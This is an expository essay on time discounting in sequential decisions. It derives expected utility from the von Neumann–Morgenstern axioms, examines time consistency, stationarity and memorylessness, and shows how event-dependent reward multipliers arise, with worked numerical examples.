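# Time-consistent discounting in sequential decisions: event-dependent multipliers, temporal indifference and the single discount factor

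## Sequences of events, lotteries and expected utility

Discounting is the practice of giving less weight to a benefit or a cost the later it comes. In the usual model an agent faces a sequence of events $e_1, e_2, \dots, e_n$. Each event carries a number, its reward $r(e_i)$, and each step of delay multiplies that number by the same discount factor $\gamma$, normally between 0 and 1. The value of the whole sequence is

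$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\gamma^{\,i-1}r(e_i)=r(e_1)+\gamma\, r(e_2)+\gamma^2 r(e_3)+\dots$$

and the agent prefers the sequence with the higher total. With $\gamma=0.9$, three events with a reward of 10 each come to 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1.

The formula is a substantive assumption, since many rankings do not fit it. Suppose a woman eats out on two evenings, choosing Italian (I) or Thai (T) each time, and likes variety. She prefers (I, T) to (I, I), and (T, I) to (T, T). Under the formula, her first preference means $r(I)+\gamma r(T)>r(I)+\gamma r(I)$, hence $\gamma r(T)>\gamma r(I)$, while her second means $\gamma r(I)>\gamma r(T)$. No rewards and discount factor can satisfy both. Her taste is not strange. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) use the same two cuisines in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a survey of the economics of discounting, to show how much the model assumes, and they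 find no compelling reason why last night's dinner should not matter tonight.

Anyone who writes down the sum therefore makes a claim about what the agent prefers, and the claim can be false. What conditions must a ranking of sequences satisfy for there to be one reward per event, and a single $\gamma$ for all events, such that the sum orders the sequences as the agent does?

### Events, sequences and lotteries

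An event is one step of a sequence, such as a dinner, a payment or a move in a game. The set of possible events is $\mathcal{E}$, and $\mathcal{E}^*$ is the set of all finite sequences of events, including the empty sequence $\varepsilon$. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) uses this setup. Other work in reinforcement learning, the part of computer science in which a program learns from numerical rewards, builds events from smaller parts. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023), an event is an observation and the action that follows it. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022), it is a state, an action and the next state. Abstract events can follow one another in any order, but an event built from states must begin in the state where the previous one ended.

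A lottery is a probability distribution over finitely many sequences. Two operations on lotteries do most of the work.

Placing an event $e$ before a sequence $\tau$ gives the longer sequence $e\cdot\tau$, so $I\cdot(T,T)=(I,T,T)$. Placing it before a lottery puts it in front of every sequence that the lottery might deliver:

$$I\cdot\left(\tfrac13 (T,T)+\tfrac23 (I)\right)=\tfrac13 (I,T,T)+\tfrac23 (I,I).$$

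The event is now certain and the probabilities of what follows are unchanged. (The plus sign lists possibilities; nobody is adding up dinners.)

Mixing two lotteries $p$ and $q$ with weight $\alpha$ gives $\alpha p+(1-\alpha)q$. The agent can be thought of as flipping a coin that lands heads with probability $\alpha$, then playing $p$ on heads and $q$ on tails. If $p$ is a Thai dinner for certain and $q$ is an even chance of a Thai dinner or nothing, mixing them with $\alpha=0.6$ gives a Thai dinner with probability $0.6+0.4\times 0.5=0.8$.

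Lotteries are needed because a ranking of sequences doesn't show how much better one sequence is than another. Suppose an agent prefers $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that this doesn't determine whether the agent would rather have $y$ for certain or an even chance of $x$ or $z$. That depends on how much better each is than the next, which we can learn from the agent's choices between lotteries.

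### Four axioms and what they yield

We write $p\succsim q$ when the agent likes $p$ at least as much as $q$, $p\succ q$ when it strictly prefers $p$, and $p\sim q$ when it is indifferent between them. In their 1940s work on game theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern based expected utility on conditions now usually stated as four axioms.

Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries $p$ and $q$, either $p\succsim q$ or $q\succsim p$. Someone equally happy with an apple and a banana satisfies it, because indifference means that both relations hold. Someone who cannot compare two options violates it. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as a pair that people have trouble comparing.

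Transitivity requires that if $p\succsim q$ and $q\succsim r$, then $p\succsim r$. A person who prefers a car to a boat and a boat to a bicycle must prefer the car to the bicycle. If she preferred the bicycle to the car, she would pay a little for each of three swaps and end up with the item she started with.

Independence requires that for every $\alpha$ above 0 and up to 1,

$$p\succsim q \iff \alpha p+(1-\alpha)r\succsim \alpha q+(1-\alpha)r.$$

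Suppose an agent chooses whether a coin gives an apple or a banana on heads, and it gives chocolate on tails either way. An agent who prefers apples to bananas should choose the apple, however the coin is weighted. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend this by imagining that the coin has already landed but nobody has looked. If it shows tails, the choice makes no difference, and if it shows heads, the apple is better. Their printed axiom also covers a coin that always lands tails. Both options are then the same lottery, so the axiom would force the agent to be indifferent between all lotteries. The 2025 paper excludes that case. People break this axiom more famously than the other three, in the pairs of gambles known as the Allais paradox.

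Continuity requires that if $p\succsim q\succsim r$, then some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is exactly as good as $q$. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) illustrates this with holidays. Suppose someone prefers Paris to Rome and Rome to a remote village. At some probability of Paris, she is indifferent between going to Rome and taking a gamble between Paris and the village. An agent who considers an outcome so bad that no chance of it is worth taking would violate the axiom, and representing her preferences would require a list of utilities, compared in order of priority, instead of a single number.

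The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility $u$, a number for each sequence, such that

$$p\succsim q \iff \sum_{\tau}p(\tau)\,u(\tau)\ \ge\ \sum_{\tau}q(\tau)\,u(\tau).$$

The agent always takes the lottery with the higher expected utility. Li has written the proof for finite sets of outcomes in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

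The proof constructs $u$ from the probabilities that make someone indifferent between a sequence and a lottery. Suppose Paris has utility 1 and the village has utility 0. If the traveller is indifferent between Rome and a lottery that gives Paris with probability 0.7 and otherwise the village, Rome has utility 0.7. The set $\mathcal{E}^*$ is infinite and may have no best or worst member, but any two sequences $x\succ y$ can serve as reference points, with $u(x)=1$ and $u(y)=0$. For a sequence $\tau$ between them, continuity implies that there is an $\alpha$ with $\tau\sim\alpha x+(1-\alpha)y$, so $u(\tau)=\alpha$. If $\tau$ is better than $x$, there is an $\alpha$ with $x\sim\alpha\tau+(1-\alpha)y$, so $u(\tau)=1/\alpha$. If $\tau$ is worse than $y$, there is an $\alpha$ with $y\sim\alpha x+(1-\alpha)\tau$, so $u(\tau)=-\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. Independence then ensures that the expected value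 of $u$ ranks all lotteries in order of preference.

### How much of the utility is arbitrary

The 1 and the 0 were free choices. With 5 for Paris and 1 for the village, Rome would get 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.8. (Li gives the same example and prints 3.5, a slip of arithmetic.) The break-even probability of 0.7 is a fact about the traveller, so every correct utility must put Rome 70 per cent of the way from the village to Paris. Once two reference points have their numbers, all the other numbers follow. The second half of the theorem puts this in general terms: $v$ represents the same preferences as $u$ exactly when

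$$v=au+b \quad\text{with } a>0.$$

Utility here is more than ordinal, although Li describes it as an ordinal concept. An ordinal scale preserves only order, whereas here the ratio of any two utility differences is the same on every admissible scale.

The empty sequence is a natural zero for utility, so set $u(\varepsilon)=0$. If $u$ and $au+b$ both give the empty sequence 0, then $b=0$, and only the scale $a$ remains free. The sign of $u(\tau)$ then shows whether the agent prefers $\tau$ to having nothing happen. Define the reward of an event as the utility of the sequence that consists of it alone, $r(e)=u(e)$. Doubling every reward leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, but adding a constant to every reward can change them, because longer sequences include the constant more times. For example, with $\gamma=1$, the agent prefers one event of reward 3 to two events of reward 1 each, since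 $3>2$. If we add 2 to every reward, she prefers the two events, since $6>5$.

Proofs about discounting repeatedly use a uniqueness result. If ranking lotteries by the expected value of either of two functions gives the same order, then one function is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Proofs use this result to derive mathematical consequences from axioms such as memorylessness, under which lotteries keep their order when the same event precedes them all.

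### Any number for any sequence

The four axioms place no restriction on how the utilities of different sequences relate to one another. If we assign any numbers to the sequences in $\mathcal{E}^*$, with 0 for $\varepsilon$, then by the theorem an agent that ranks lotteries by the expected value of those numbers satisfies every axiom. The utility of (I, T) can therefore be unrelated to the utilities of (I) and (T). With only two kinds of event, we would have to choose a utility for each of the 2,046 non-empty sequences of up to ten steps, whereas a discounted sum requires only three numbers, the two rewards and $\gamma$.

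The independence axiom allows preferences about one dinner to depend on another dinner in the same sequence. In the coin example, the chocolate and the apple never both arrive because they belong to different ways the coin could fall, whereas in a sequence both dinners happen. Frederick and colleagues draw this distinction in calling the axiom analogous to, but fundamentally different from, the assumption, built into the discounted sum, that consumption in one period does not affect preferences about another. The woman who likes variety violates that assumption about consumption but can satisfy all four axioms.

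In an example from Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, an agent starts at $s_0$, passes through either $s_1$ or $\hat s_1$ to reach $s_2$, and then moves to either $s_3$ or $\hat s_3$. The axioms permit it to prefer $s_3$ if it came through $s_1$, and $\hat s_3$ if it came through $\hat s_1$. Such an agent has to remember its route to choose at $s_2$, even though its options there are the same either way. Economic models of habit have the same structure. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the example of a person whose higher consumption today raises her level of habit tomorrow, so that the same plan for later consumption can have a different utility.

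One can still speak of rewards for such agents. Bowling and colleagues note that the reward of an event $e$ after a history $h$ can always be defined as the change in utility that it brings:

$$r(e;h)=u(h\cdot e)-u(h).$$

Here are utilities that fit the woman with two evenings out, and the rewards that they imply.

| Sequence | Utility | Reward of the last dinner |
|---|---|---|
| (I) | 10 | 10 |
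| (T) | 8 | 8 |
| (I, I) | 13 | 3 |
| (I, T) | 17 | 7 |
| (T, I) | 16 | 8 |
| (T, T) | 10 | 2 |

The changes in utility along a sequence add up to $u(e_1,\dots,e_n)-u(\varepsilon)$, the utility of the sequence, because the intermediate terms cancel. So every agent who satisfies the four axioms maximises an expected sum of rewards, in this weak sense. However, an Italian dinner then has no fixed reward, since it is worth 10, 8 or 3 depending on what came before. Bowling and colleagues object that computing such a reward generally requires a complete memory of the past, which may be more than a bounded agent or observer can manage.

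If rewards may vary with history, the discount factor also loses its meaning, because any positive value fits any agent. For any positive $\gamma$, we can define the reward of the event in position $i$ as its change in utility divided by $\gamma^{\,i-1}$, and the discounted sum then equals $u$ exactly. With $\gamma=0.5$, the second Italian dinner in (I, I) has a reward of 6 instead of 3, and the total is still 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 13. The formula rules out some utility functions only when each event must have the same reward wherever it occurs.

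### Rewards derived from preferences

Older models of discounting instead start with a given stream of money or consumption, attach a utility to the amount in each period, and use weights to represent how much each period matters to the agent. In the discounted-utility model that Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937, the weight on utility $k$ periods ahead is $1/(1+\rho)^k$, where $\rho$ is the discount rate, so a rate of 10 per cent corresponds to $\gamma\approx0.91$. Frederick and colleagues quote Samuelson calling it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that people maximise this weighted sum. Tjalling Koopmans derived the model from axioms in 1960, though he too doubted that its independence assumption was realistic.

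Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that Samuelson's main purpose was to measure utility on a scale with meaningful differences, and that he used choices over time to do so. Samuelson assumed exponential discounting to get the measurement. Von Neumann and Morgenstern get it from lotteries, with no assumption about time, so the form of discounting can be tested.

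In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) observe that a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself and gets its meaning only from the preferences it helps to represent. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) likewise treats the discount function, along with the reward, as something to derive from axioms on preferences.

Without lotteries, choices over time can leave the discount factor undetermined. Fievet notes, citing work by Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein, that the same preferences over time can fit several discount rates, each with its own utility function. Suppose an agent compares single prizes, each arriving at some date, and is indifferent between a prize of utility 90 now and one of utility 100 a step later. This fits a discount factor of 0.9. It also fits a discount factor of 0.81 if the utilities are squared to 8,100 and 10,000. As long as all utilities are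 positive, squaring them and the discount factor leaves every other comparison between two dated prizes unchanged too. But it can change how the agent ranks a gamble. Suppose the agent can choose between a prize of utility 60 now and an even chance of getting either the prize of utility 100 now or nothing. The certain prize has the higher expected utility under the original numbers, 60 against 50, but the gamble does under the squared numbers, 5,000 against 3,600. The agent's choice therefore shows which of the two discount factors is wrong.

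## What time consistency requires of discounting

The best-known argument for a single discount factor appeals to time consistency, the requirement that an agent still prefer its earlier plan when the time comes to carry it out. Callender (2021) describes a "Standard Model", common to philosophy and the sciences, on which a rational person discounts future utility exponentially, by powers of one factor. Time consistency requires exponential discounting if the weight on a reward depends only on how far away the reward is, but it is a weaker constraint if the weight can vary in other ways.

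Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, distinguished weights that depend on delay from weights that depend on calendar date. The weight he gives to drinking champagne on 26 September might depend on how far off that day is, or on its being his birthday. A weight based on delay changes as the day approaches, while a weight based on the date stays the same. A weight can also depend on events. The champagne might matter less to him if he falls ill in August, regardless of the date or the delay.

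### Weights that depend on delay

Suppose an agent multiplies a reward $k$ steps away by a positive weight $D(k)$, with $D(0)=1$, and always counts the steps from the present. It compares a reward $a$ in $k$ steps with a reward $b$ in $k+j$ steps. Today it prefers $a$ if

$$D(k)\,a>D(k+j)\,b,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \frac ab>\frac{D(k+j)}{D(k)}.$$

Once $k$ steps have passed, $a$ is available immediately and $b$ is $j$ steps away, so the agent prefers $a$ if $a/b>D(j)$. If these two thresholds differ, any pair of rewards whose ratio lies between them produces a reversal. Consistency for all positive rewards therefore requires

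$$\frac{D(k+j)}{D(k)}=D(j)\quad\text{for all } k \text{ and } j,$$

so the ratio on the left cannot depend on $k$. Taking $j=1$ and writing $\gamma$ for $D(1)$ gives $D(k+1)=\gamma D(k)$, and hence $D(k)=\gamma^k$. Conversely, powers of one factor never cause a reversal. When $k$ steps pass, every remaining weight grows by the same factor $1/\gamma^k$, so all plans for the remaining steps keep their order.

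Strotz proved this in continuous time, for a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over a period. In his example, someone who decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 will confirm the decision in 1957 if the relative importance of the two years has not changed. The proof does not require $\gamma$ to be below 1.

The usual example of an inconsistent rule is hyperbolic discounting, here with $D(k)=1/(1+k)$. The agent prefers a reward of 10 now to a reward of 15 one step later, since the later reward is worth only 7.5 to it. If we add ten steps to both delays, the 10 is worth 10/11 ≈ 0.91 and the 15 is worth 15/12 = 1.25, so the agent plans to wait for the 15, but ten steps later it takes the 10. The ratio $D(k+1)/D(k)$ is 1/2 when $k=0$ and 11/12 when $k=10$, so the agent is much less patient about a one-step wait when the wait is about to begin.

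Such a reversal can leave an agent worse off than if it had never started. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) applies the same weights to someone considering a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit that follows has a reward of 30. At the outset the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is more than the 0 she gets from staying at home. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home, having paid for a membership she doesn't use.

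Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give a more extreme case. An agent can stop at step $t$ and collect a reward of $t/(t+1)$, or continue. It gives full weight to the current step and the next one, and no weight to anything later. At step 1 it continues because it prefers 2/3 at the next step to 1/2 now. At step 2 it continues again, for 3/4 instead of 2/3. The next reward is always larger, so the agent never collects anything. An agent with $\gamma=0.9$ stops at step 3, because 0.75 now is worth more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

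An agent that foresees its own reversals can do better. Strotz described two strategies: committing in advance, even if that means giving something up, or choosing the best plan among those it will actually follow. Lattimore and Hutter treat the second as a game in which each step has its own player. In their stopping problem, one stable solution is to stop at every even step. The player at step 2 then stops and collects 2/3, because if it continued, the player at step 3 would continue too, and any reward at step 4 lies beyond the step-2 player's horizon. Stopping at every odd step is also stable but yields only 1/2. Lattimore and Hutter see this ambiguity as a reason to use consistent weights.

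### Weights that depend on the date

Lattimore and Hutter let the agent use a different set of weights at every date. Write $d^k_t$ for the weight that an agent at date $k$ puts on a reward at date $t$. They prove that the agent is time-consistent exactly when, for each $k$, there is a positive number $\alpha_k$ such that

$$d^k_t=\alpha_k\,d^1_t\quad\text{for all } t\ge k.$$

The proof again uses pairs of rewards. The weights affect a choice between a reward at date $t_1$ and one at date $t_2$ only through their ratio, so if that ratio changed between date 1 and date $k$, the ranking of some pair of rewards would change. The ratios must therefore stay fixed, so the weights used at date $k$ are all the same multiple of those used at date 1.

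This condition allows any schedule of weights, provided that the weight on each date never changes. Let the weight on date $t$ be $1/t^2$. At date 1, a reward at date 2 counts for a quarter as much as an immediate one. At date 10, a reward at date 11 counts for 100/121, or about 83 per cent, as much as an immediate one. The agent becomes more patient as it ages, yet it never revises a plan, because at date 1 it already gave date 11 about 83 per cent of the weight of date 10. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes this kind of growing horizon as an advantage of a consistent discount function.

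The same distinction explains why a fixed lifetime is consistent and a moving horizon is not. An agent that cares equally about every step up to step 100 and not at all about later steps never changes its mind, but one that always cares about only the next two steps does, as in the stopping problem. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) uses a fixed lifetime for this reason. Lattimore and Hutter note a drawback, which is that someone has to know the lifetime in advance.

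Strotz's result follows as a special case. If the weights depend only on delay, then $d^2_{t+1}=d^1_t$. Consistency also requires $d^2_{t+1}=\alpha_2 d^1_{t+1}$, so each weight is $1/\alpha_2$ times the one before. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (Dong-Xuan and Bich, 2024) describes this case differently. Among sequences of weights that sum to 1, only exponential ones stay the same when the first weight is dropped and the rest are rescaled to sum to 1 again. (The exception is the exponential case that puts all the weight on the present, which leaves nothing to rescale.) An agent with other weights can still be consistent if it attaches them to dates rather than delays.

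### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

The argument from consistency to a single factor therefore needs another premise. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, set it out using preferences between dated payments. Let $(x,s)$ be a payment of $x$ at time $s$, and let $\sim_t$ mean that the agent is indifferent at time $t$. Each of his three properties starts from the same indifference, $(x,t+a)\sim_t(y,t+b)$, and holds if that indifference is equivalent to another one, for all payments, delays and times:

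- Stationarity: $(x,t'+a)\sim_t(y,t'+b)$. Both payments move and the time of judgement stays put.
- Time invariance: $(x,t'+a)\sim_{t'}(y,t'+b)$. The payments and the time of judgement move together.
- Time consistency: $(x,t+a)\sim_{t'}(y,t+b)$. Only the time of judgement moves.

Any two of stationarity, invariance and consistency imply the third. For example, stationarity follows from the other two because invariance lets us move the payments and the time of judgement from $t$ to $t'$, and consistency then lets us move the time of judgement back to $t$.

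No single property implies either of the others. The hyperbolic agent is time-invariant, because it applies the same rule every day, but it is neither stationary nor consistent. The agent with weights $1/t^2$ is consistent but neither stationary nor time-invariant. An agent that discounts by powers of 0.9 this month and powers of 0.8 next month is stationary at each date but neither time-invariant nor consistent. Millner and Heal use this distinction in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* to argue that a group's preferences can be consistent if they need not be time-invariant.

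Halevy tested the three properties on first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. He asked how much they would have to receive a week later to give up a payment of $100, with the later amount ranging from $99 to $110. They answered once for a $100 payment that day, once for a $100 payment four weeks later, and again when the four weeks were up. A second version had a gap of five weeks and didn't tell students in advance that they would choose again. The table counts students by which properties their choices satisfied. It has no rows for exactly two properties, since any two imply the third.

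| Properties satisfied | Main experiment | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 | 22 |
| Time invariance only | 12 | 6 |
| Stationarity only | 25 | 12 |
| Time consistency only | 15 | 3 |
| None | 24 | 16 |
| Total | 117 | 59 |

In the main experiment, 56 of the 117 students (48 per cent) were time-consistent, or about 60 per cent if differences of up to $1 don't count. Using stationarity on the first day as the test of consistency would have misclassified 40 students. Of these, 25 were stationary but changed their choices later, and 15 were consistent without being stationary. These counts are sensitive to small errors, because a student whose answers shift by a couple of dollars moves to another category.

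Halevy suggests that risk may explain the 15. Suppose a student thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the experimenter will ever come back, and will trust him completely if he does. On the first day she takes $100 at once over $110 in a week, because the later payment is worth only $88 to her. She also prefers $110 in five weeks to $100 in four, since both depend on his return and the $110 is worth $88 to her and the $100 only $80. If he returns in week four, she trusts him and still prefers to wait for the $110. She has kept to her plan, although her choices on the first day were not stationary.

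### Weights that depend on events

What changed the student's patience was the experimenter's return, which is an event. In general, let each event $e$ have a reward $r(e)$ and a positive multiplier $m(e)$ on everything that follows it. A sequence then has the utility

$$r(e_1)+m(e_1)\,r(e_2)+m(e_1)m(e_2)\,r(e_3)+\dots$$

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh proved that preferences have this form if they satisfy memorylessness and the four axioms of expected utility. Bowling and colleagues use the same sum, with multipliers between 0 and 1, because it covers several objectives at once. Setting every multiplier to 1 gives an undiscounted total, setting them all to the same smaller number gives ordinary discounting, and a multiplier of 0 marks the end of a task.

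Suppose the history $h=(e_1,\dots,e_n)$ has already happened, and let $M(h)=m(e_1)\cdots m(e_n)$ be the product of its multipliers. For any continuation $\tau$, the utility of the whole sequence is $u(h\cdot\tau)=u(h)+M(h)\,u(\tau)$. The difference between two continuations is then

$$u(h\cdot\tau)-u(h\cdot\tau')=M(h)\,\big(u(\tau)-u(\tau')\big).$$

Every continuation has the same past, so $M(h)$ multiplies both sides of the comparison and cannot change which is larger. The plan that was better beforehand is still better afterwards, even if no two events have the same multiplier.

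For example, suppose a quiet year has a multiplier of 0.9, a year on a dangerous expedition has a multiplier of 0.5, and both have a reward of 0. An agent can take a payment worth 10 now or wait through a quiet year for one worth 15. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 15 = 13.5, so the agent waits. If an expedition comes before this choice, the two options are worth 5 and 6.75 as seen from before the expedition, so the agent still prefers to wait. If the waiting year is itself an expedition, waiting is worth 0.5 × 15 = 7.5, so the agent takes the 10, as it would have planned from any earlier point. The agent never reverses a choice, even though it discounts some years more than others.

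This also holds when chance affects which history occurs. A plan may specify a separate continuation for each possible history. Changing the continuation after $h$ affects only the part of expected utility that comes from $h$. In that part, the probability of $h$ multiplies the value of every option by the same factor, as $M(h)$ does.

Strotz's theorem is compatible with this because it concerns only the part of the weight that depends on delay. Strotz allowed the utility at each date to depend in any way on whole paths of consumption, as long as it didn't depend on the present date. The product of the earlier multipliers and the reward at a given step is such a utility. When the utility includes the multipliers, the remaining weight is 1 at every delay, which is a power of a single factor, as the theorem requires.

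### Two premises inside memorylessness

The agent ranks continuations by $\succsim$ at the start and by $\succsim_h$ after $h$ has happened. Memorylessness requires that $h\cdot p\succsim h\cdot q$ exactly when $p\succsim q$. This condition combines two claims, so it is not the same as time consistency.

$$\text{Plan agreement:}\qquad p\succsim_h q\iff h\cdot p\succsim h\cdot q$$

$$\text{Fixed ranking:}\qquad p\succsim_h q\iff p\succsim q$$

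Plan agreement is time consistency. It requires that, once $h$ has happened, the agent still wants to do what it earlier wanted to do after $h$. Fixed ranking requires the agent to rank continuations the same way whatever has happened. Again, any two of plan agreement, fixed ranking and memorylessness imply the third. Fixed ranking corresponds to Halevy's time invariance, and memorylessness corresponds to stationarity as Koopmans stated it, where the same first item precedes two streams. The hyperbolic agent has a fixed ranking because it values every continuation from the present by the same rule, but it violates plan agreement.

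Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity*, gives an example of the opposite kind. A man likes a glass of wine now and then, but not every day. He had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, but he will have one in nine days. He therefore wants wine today but not in ten days. This violates stationarity, yet he and his future self agree about both days. Schwarz traces the problem to time invariance, which does not account for what comes before and after the day in question. Halevy writes that he assumes nothing about whether preferences at one time are separable from what happens at other times. Schwarz disputes this, arguing that ranking dated payments without specifying what happens before and after them assumes that those events don't matter.

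Halevy's data suggest that they can matter even for money. In the main experiment, 25 students took the immediate $100 over every delayed amount on at least one of the two days, and only 4 of them made time-invariant choices. Halevy attributes this to a shortage of cash. A student may have money in week one but none in week four.

An agent that accepts only plan agreement can have any preferences that satisfy the four axioms. Its utility after $h$ is $u_h(\tau)=u(h\cdot\tau)-u(h)$, so it ranks continuations in the same order as it did before $h$. For example, the woman who likes variety prefers the plan of Italian then Thai, and on the second evening she still chooses Thai.

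Her preferences are time-consistent, but no multiplier fits them. A single Italian dinner is worth 10 to her and a single Thai dinner 8. If an Italian dinner had a multiplier $m(I)$, the utility of (I, I) would be $10+10\,m(I)=13$, which gives $m(I)=0.3$, but the utility of (I, T) would be $10+8\,m(I)=17$, which gives $m(I)=0.875$. Plan agreement alone allows rewards to depend on the whole history. Fixed ranking makes a multiplier for each event possible, though the multipliers can still differ.

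Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend memorylessness by analogy with prediction. If the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, they find it reasonable that the state should also contain everything needed to compare future events. This argument for fixed ranking is weaker than the case for plan agreement, because information can be useless for prediction and still matter to the agent. Knowing what she ate last night doesn't help the woman predict which restaurants are open tonight, but what she ate affects where she wants to eat. She can restore a fixed ranking by including last night's dinner in the present state, so that "Thai after Italian" and "Thai after Thai" are different events with different rewards.

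## Memorylessness and the reward multiplier of an event

Memorylessness, together with the four axioms of expected utility, implies that every event has a multiplier. Time consistency alone does not imply this. Memorylessness is a strong axiom, and the proof takes only a few lines.

### The axiom and its exception

Memorylessness requires that $h\cdot p\succsim h\cdot q$ exactly when $p\succsim q$. In Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's version, the world consists of states, $h$ is any sequence that ends in a state $s$, and $p$ and $q$ are lotteries over sequences that begin in $s$. If the effects of the agent's actions also depend only on the current state, and long-run utilities converge, the agent has an optimal policy (a rule for choosing actions) that uses only the current state.

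The equivalence causes trouble when any event can follow any other. Suppose one event is the agent's death, and the agent doesn't care what happens afterwards. It prefers an Italian dinner to nothing, but it is indifferent between death followed by an Italian dinner and death followed by nothing. A model with states can avoid the problem by sending the dead agent to a state from which every continuation is as good as none. A model with abstract events needs an exception, so Shakerinava and colleagues require that each event $e$ satisfy one of two conditions:

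$$\text{for all } p,q:\ \ e\cdot p\succsim e\cdot q\iff p\succsim q,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \text{for all } p,q:\ \ e\cdot p\sim e\cdot q.$$

An event is terminal if it makes the agent indifferent between all continuations, even if other events follow it. An event can preserve the agent's ranking of continuations or erase it completely, but it can't reverse the ranking or erase only part of it, such as the preferences about food.

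Bowling and colleagues also allow multipliers of 0. But when they prove that memorylessness is equivalent to an axiom of their own, they state memorylessness without the exception, and their proof covers only positive multipliers.

### From one ranking to two numbers

Take a utility $u$ that represents the agent's preferences, with $u(\varepsilon)=0$, and fix an event $e$ that is not terminal. Define a second function on sequences by

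$$u_e(\tau)=u(e\cdot\tau),$$

which is the utility of $\tau$ when $e$ comes first. Placing $e$ before a lottery leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the expected value of $u_e$ under $p$ is the utility of the lottery $e\cdot p$. For any two lotteries we then have

$$\mathbb E_p[u_e]\ge\mathbb E_q[u_e]\iff e\cdot p\succsim e\cdot q\iff p\succsim q\iff \mathbb E_p[u]\ge\mathbb E_q[u].$$

The outer steps hold because $u$ represents the preferences, and the middle step is memorylessness. So $u$ and $u_e$ rank all lotteries in the same order. By the uniqueness part of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, $u_e$ must be a positive multiple of $u$ plus a constant. Write $m(e)$ for the multiple and $c$ for the constant:

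$$u(e\cdot\tau)=c+m(e)\,u(\tau).$$

Setting $\tau=\varepsilon$ makes the last term vanish, so $c=u(e)=r(e)$, and

$$u(e\cdot\tau)=r(e)+m(e)\,u(\tau).$$

If $e$ is terminal, then $e\cdot\tau\sim e\cdot\varepsilon$ for every $\tau$. The utility of $e\cdot\tau$ is then always $r(e)$, and the formula holds with $m(e)=0$.

Uniqueness does most of the work in this proof. Suppose that $\tau\sim\alpha x+(1-\alpha)y$ for two reference sequences $x\succ y$. By memorylessness the agent is still indifferent, at the same odds, when $e$ comes before everything. So $\tau$ lies a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from $y$ to $x$ on the original scale, and $e\cdot\tau$ lies the same fraction of the way from $e\cdot y$ to $e\cdot x$. (The same argument works when $\tau$ is better than $x$ or worse than $y$, with the three sequences in different roles.) Equal fractions everywhere mean that the two scales are related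 by a straight line, whose slope is

$$m(e)=\frac{u(e\cdot x)-u(e\cdot y)}{u(x)-u(y)}.$$

Conversely, any utility of this form satisfies the axiom. A positive $m(e)$ preserves the order of continuations, and if $m(e)=0$, every continuation of $e$ has the same utility and $e$ is terminal.

The slope formula also shows that the multipliers are unique, because rescaling $u$ multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same number. The exception is an event after which every possible continuation has the same utility as no continuation. Then there is no difference in utility to measure, so any multiplier fits.

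With two kinds of event, memorylessness leaves only four numbers to choose, a reward and a multiplier for each kind, instead of 2,046. Making the two multipliers equal requires a further axiom, temporal indifference with a common parameter. The proof also allows multipliers of 1 or more.

### An example with two events

Let event $a$ have a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 0.9, and let event $b$ have a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 0.5. The four sequences of two events have these utilities:

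$$u(a,b)=2+0.9\times1=2.9\qquad u(b,a)=1+0.5\times2=2$$

$$u(a,a)=2+0.9\times2=3.8\qquad u(b,b)=1+0.5\times1=1.5$$

No single discount factor gives all these values with the same two rewards, because $u(a,a)$ requires a factor of 0.9 and $u(b,b)$ requires 0.5. Here is what happens to several continuations when we put $a$ or $b$ in front of them.

| Continuation | Utility on its own | Utility after $a$ | Utility after $b$ |
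|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| $(b)$ | 1 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| $(b,b)$ | 1.5 | 3.35 | 1.75 |
| $(a)$ | 2 | 3.8 | 2 |
| $(b,a)$ | 2 | 3.8 | 2 |

The order is the same in all three columns, including the tie between $(a)$ and $(b,a)$. On its own, $(b,b)$ lies halfway between $(b)$ and $(a)$, so the agent would exchange it for an even chance of either. The same is true after $a$, where 3.35 is halfway between 2.9 and 3.8, and after $b$, where 1.75 is halfway between 1.5 and 2. Only the size of the gaps changes. The difference between $(a)$ and $(b)$ is 1 on their own, 0.9 after $a$ and 0.5 after $b$.

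We can add a terminal event $z$ with a reward of 3. Any sequence that starts with $z$ is worth 3, whatever follows, while $(a,z)$ is worth 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7. The agent likes $z$ more than either of the other events, but it would rather have $a$ first, because $a$ adds no value after $z$.

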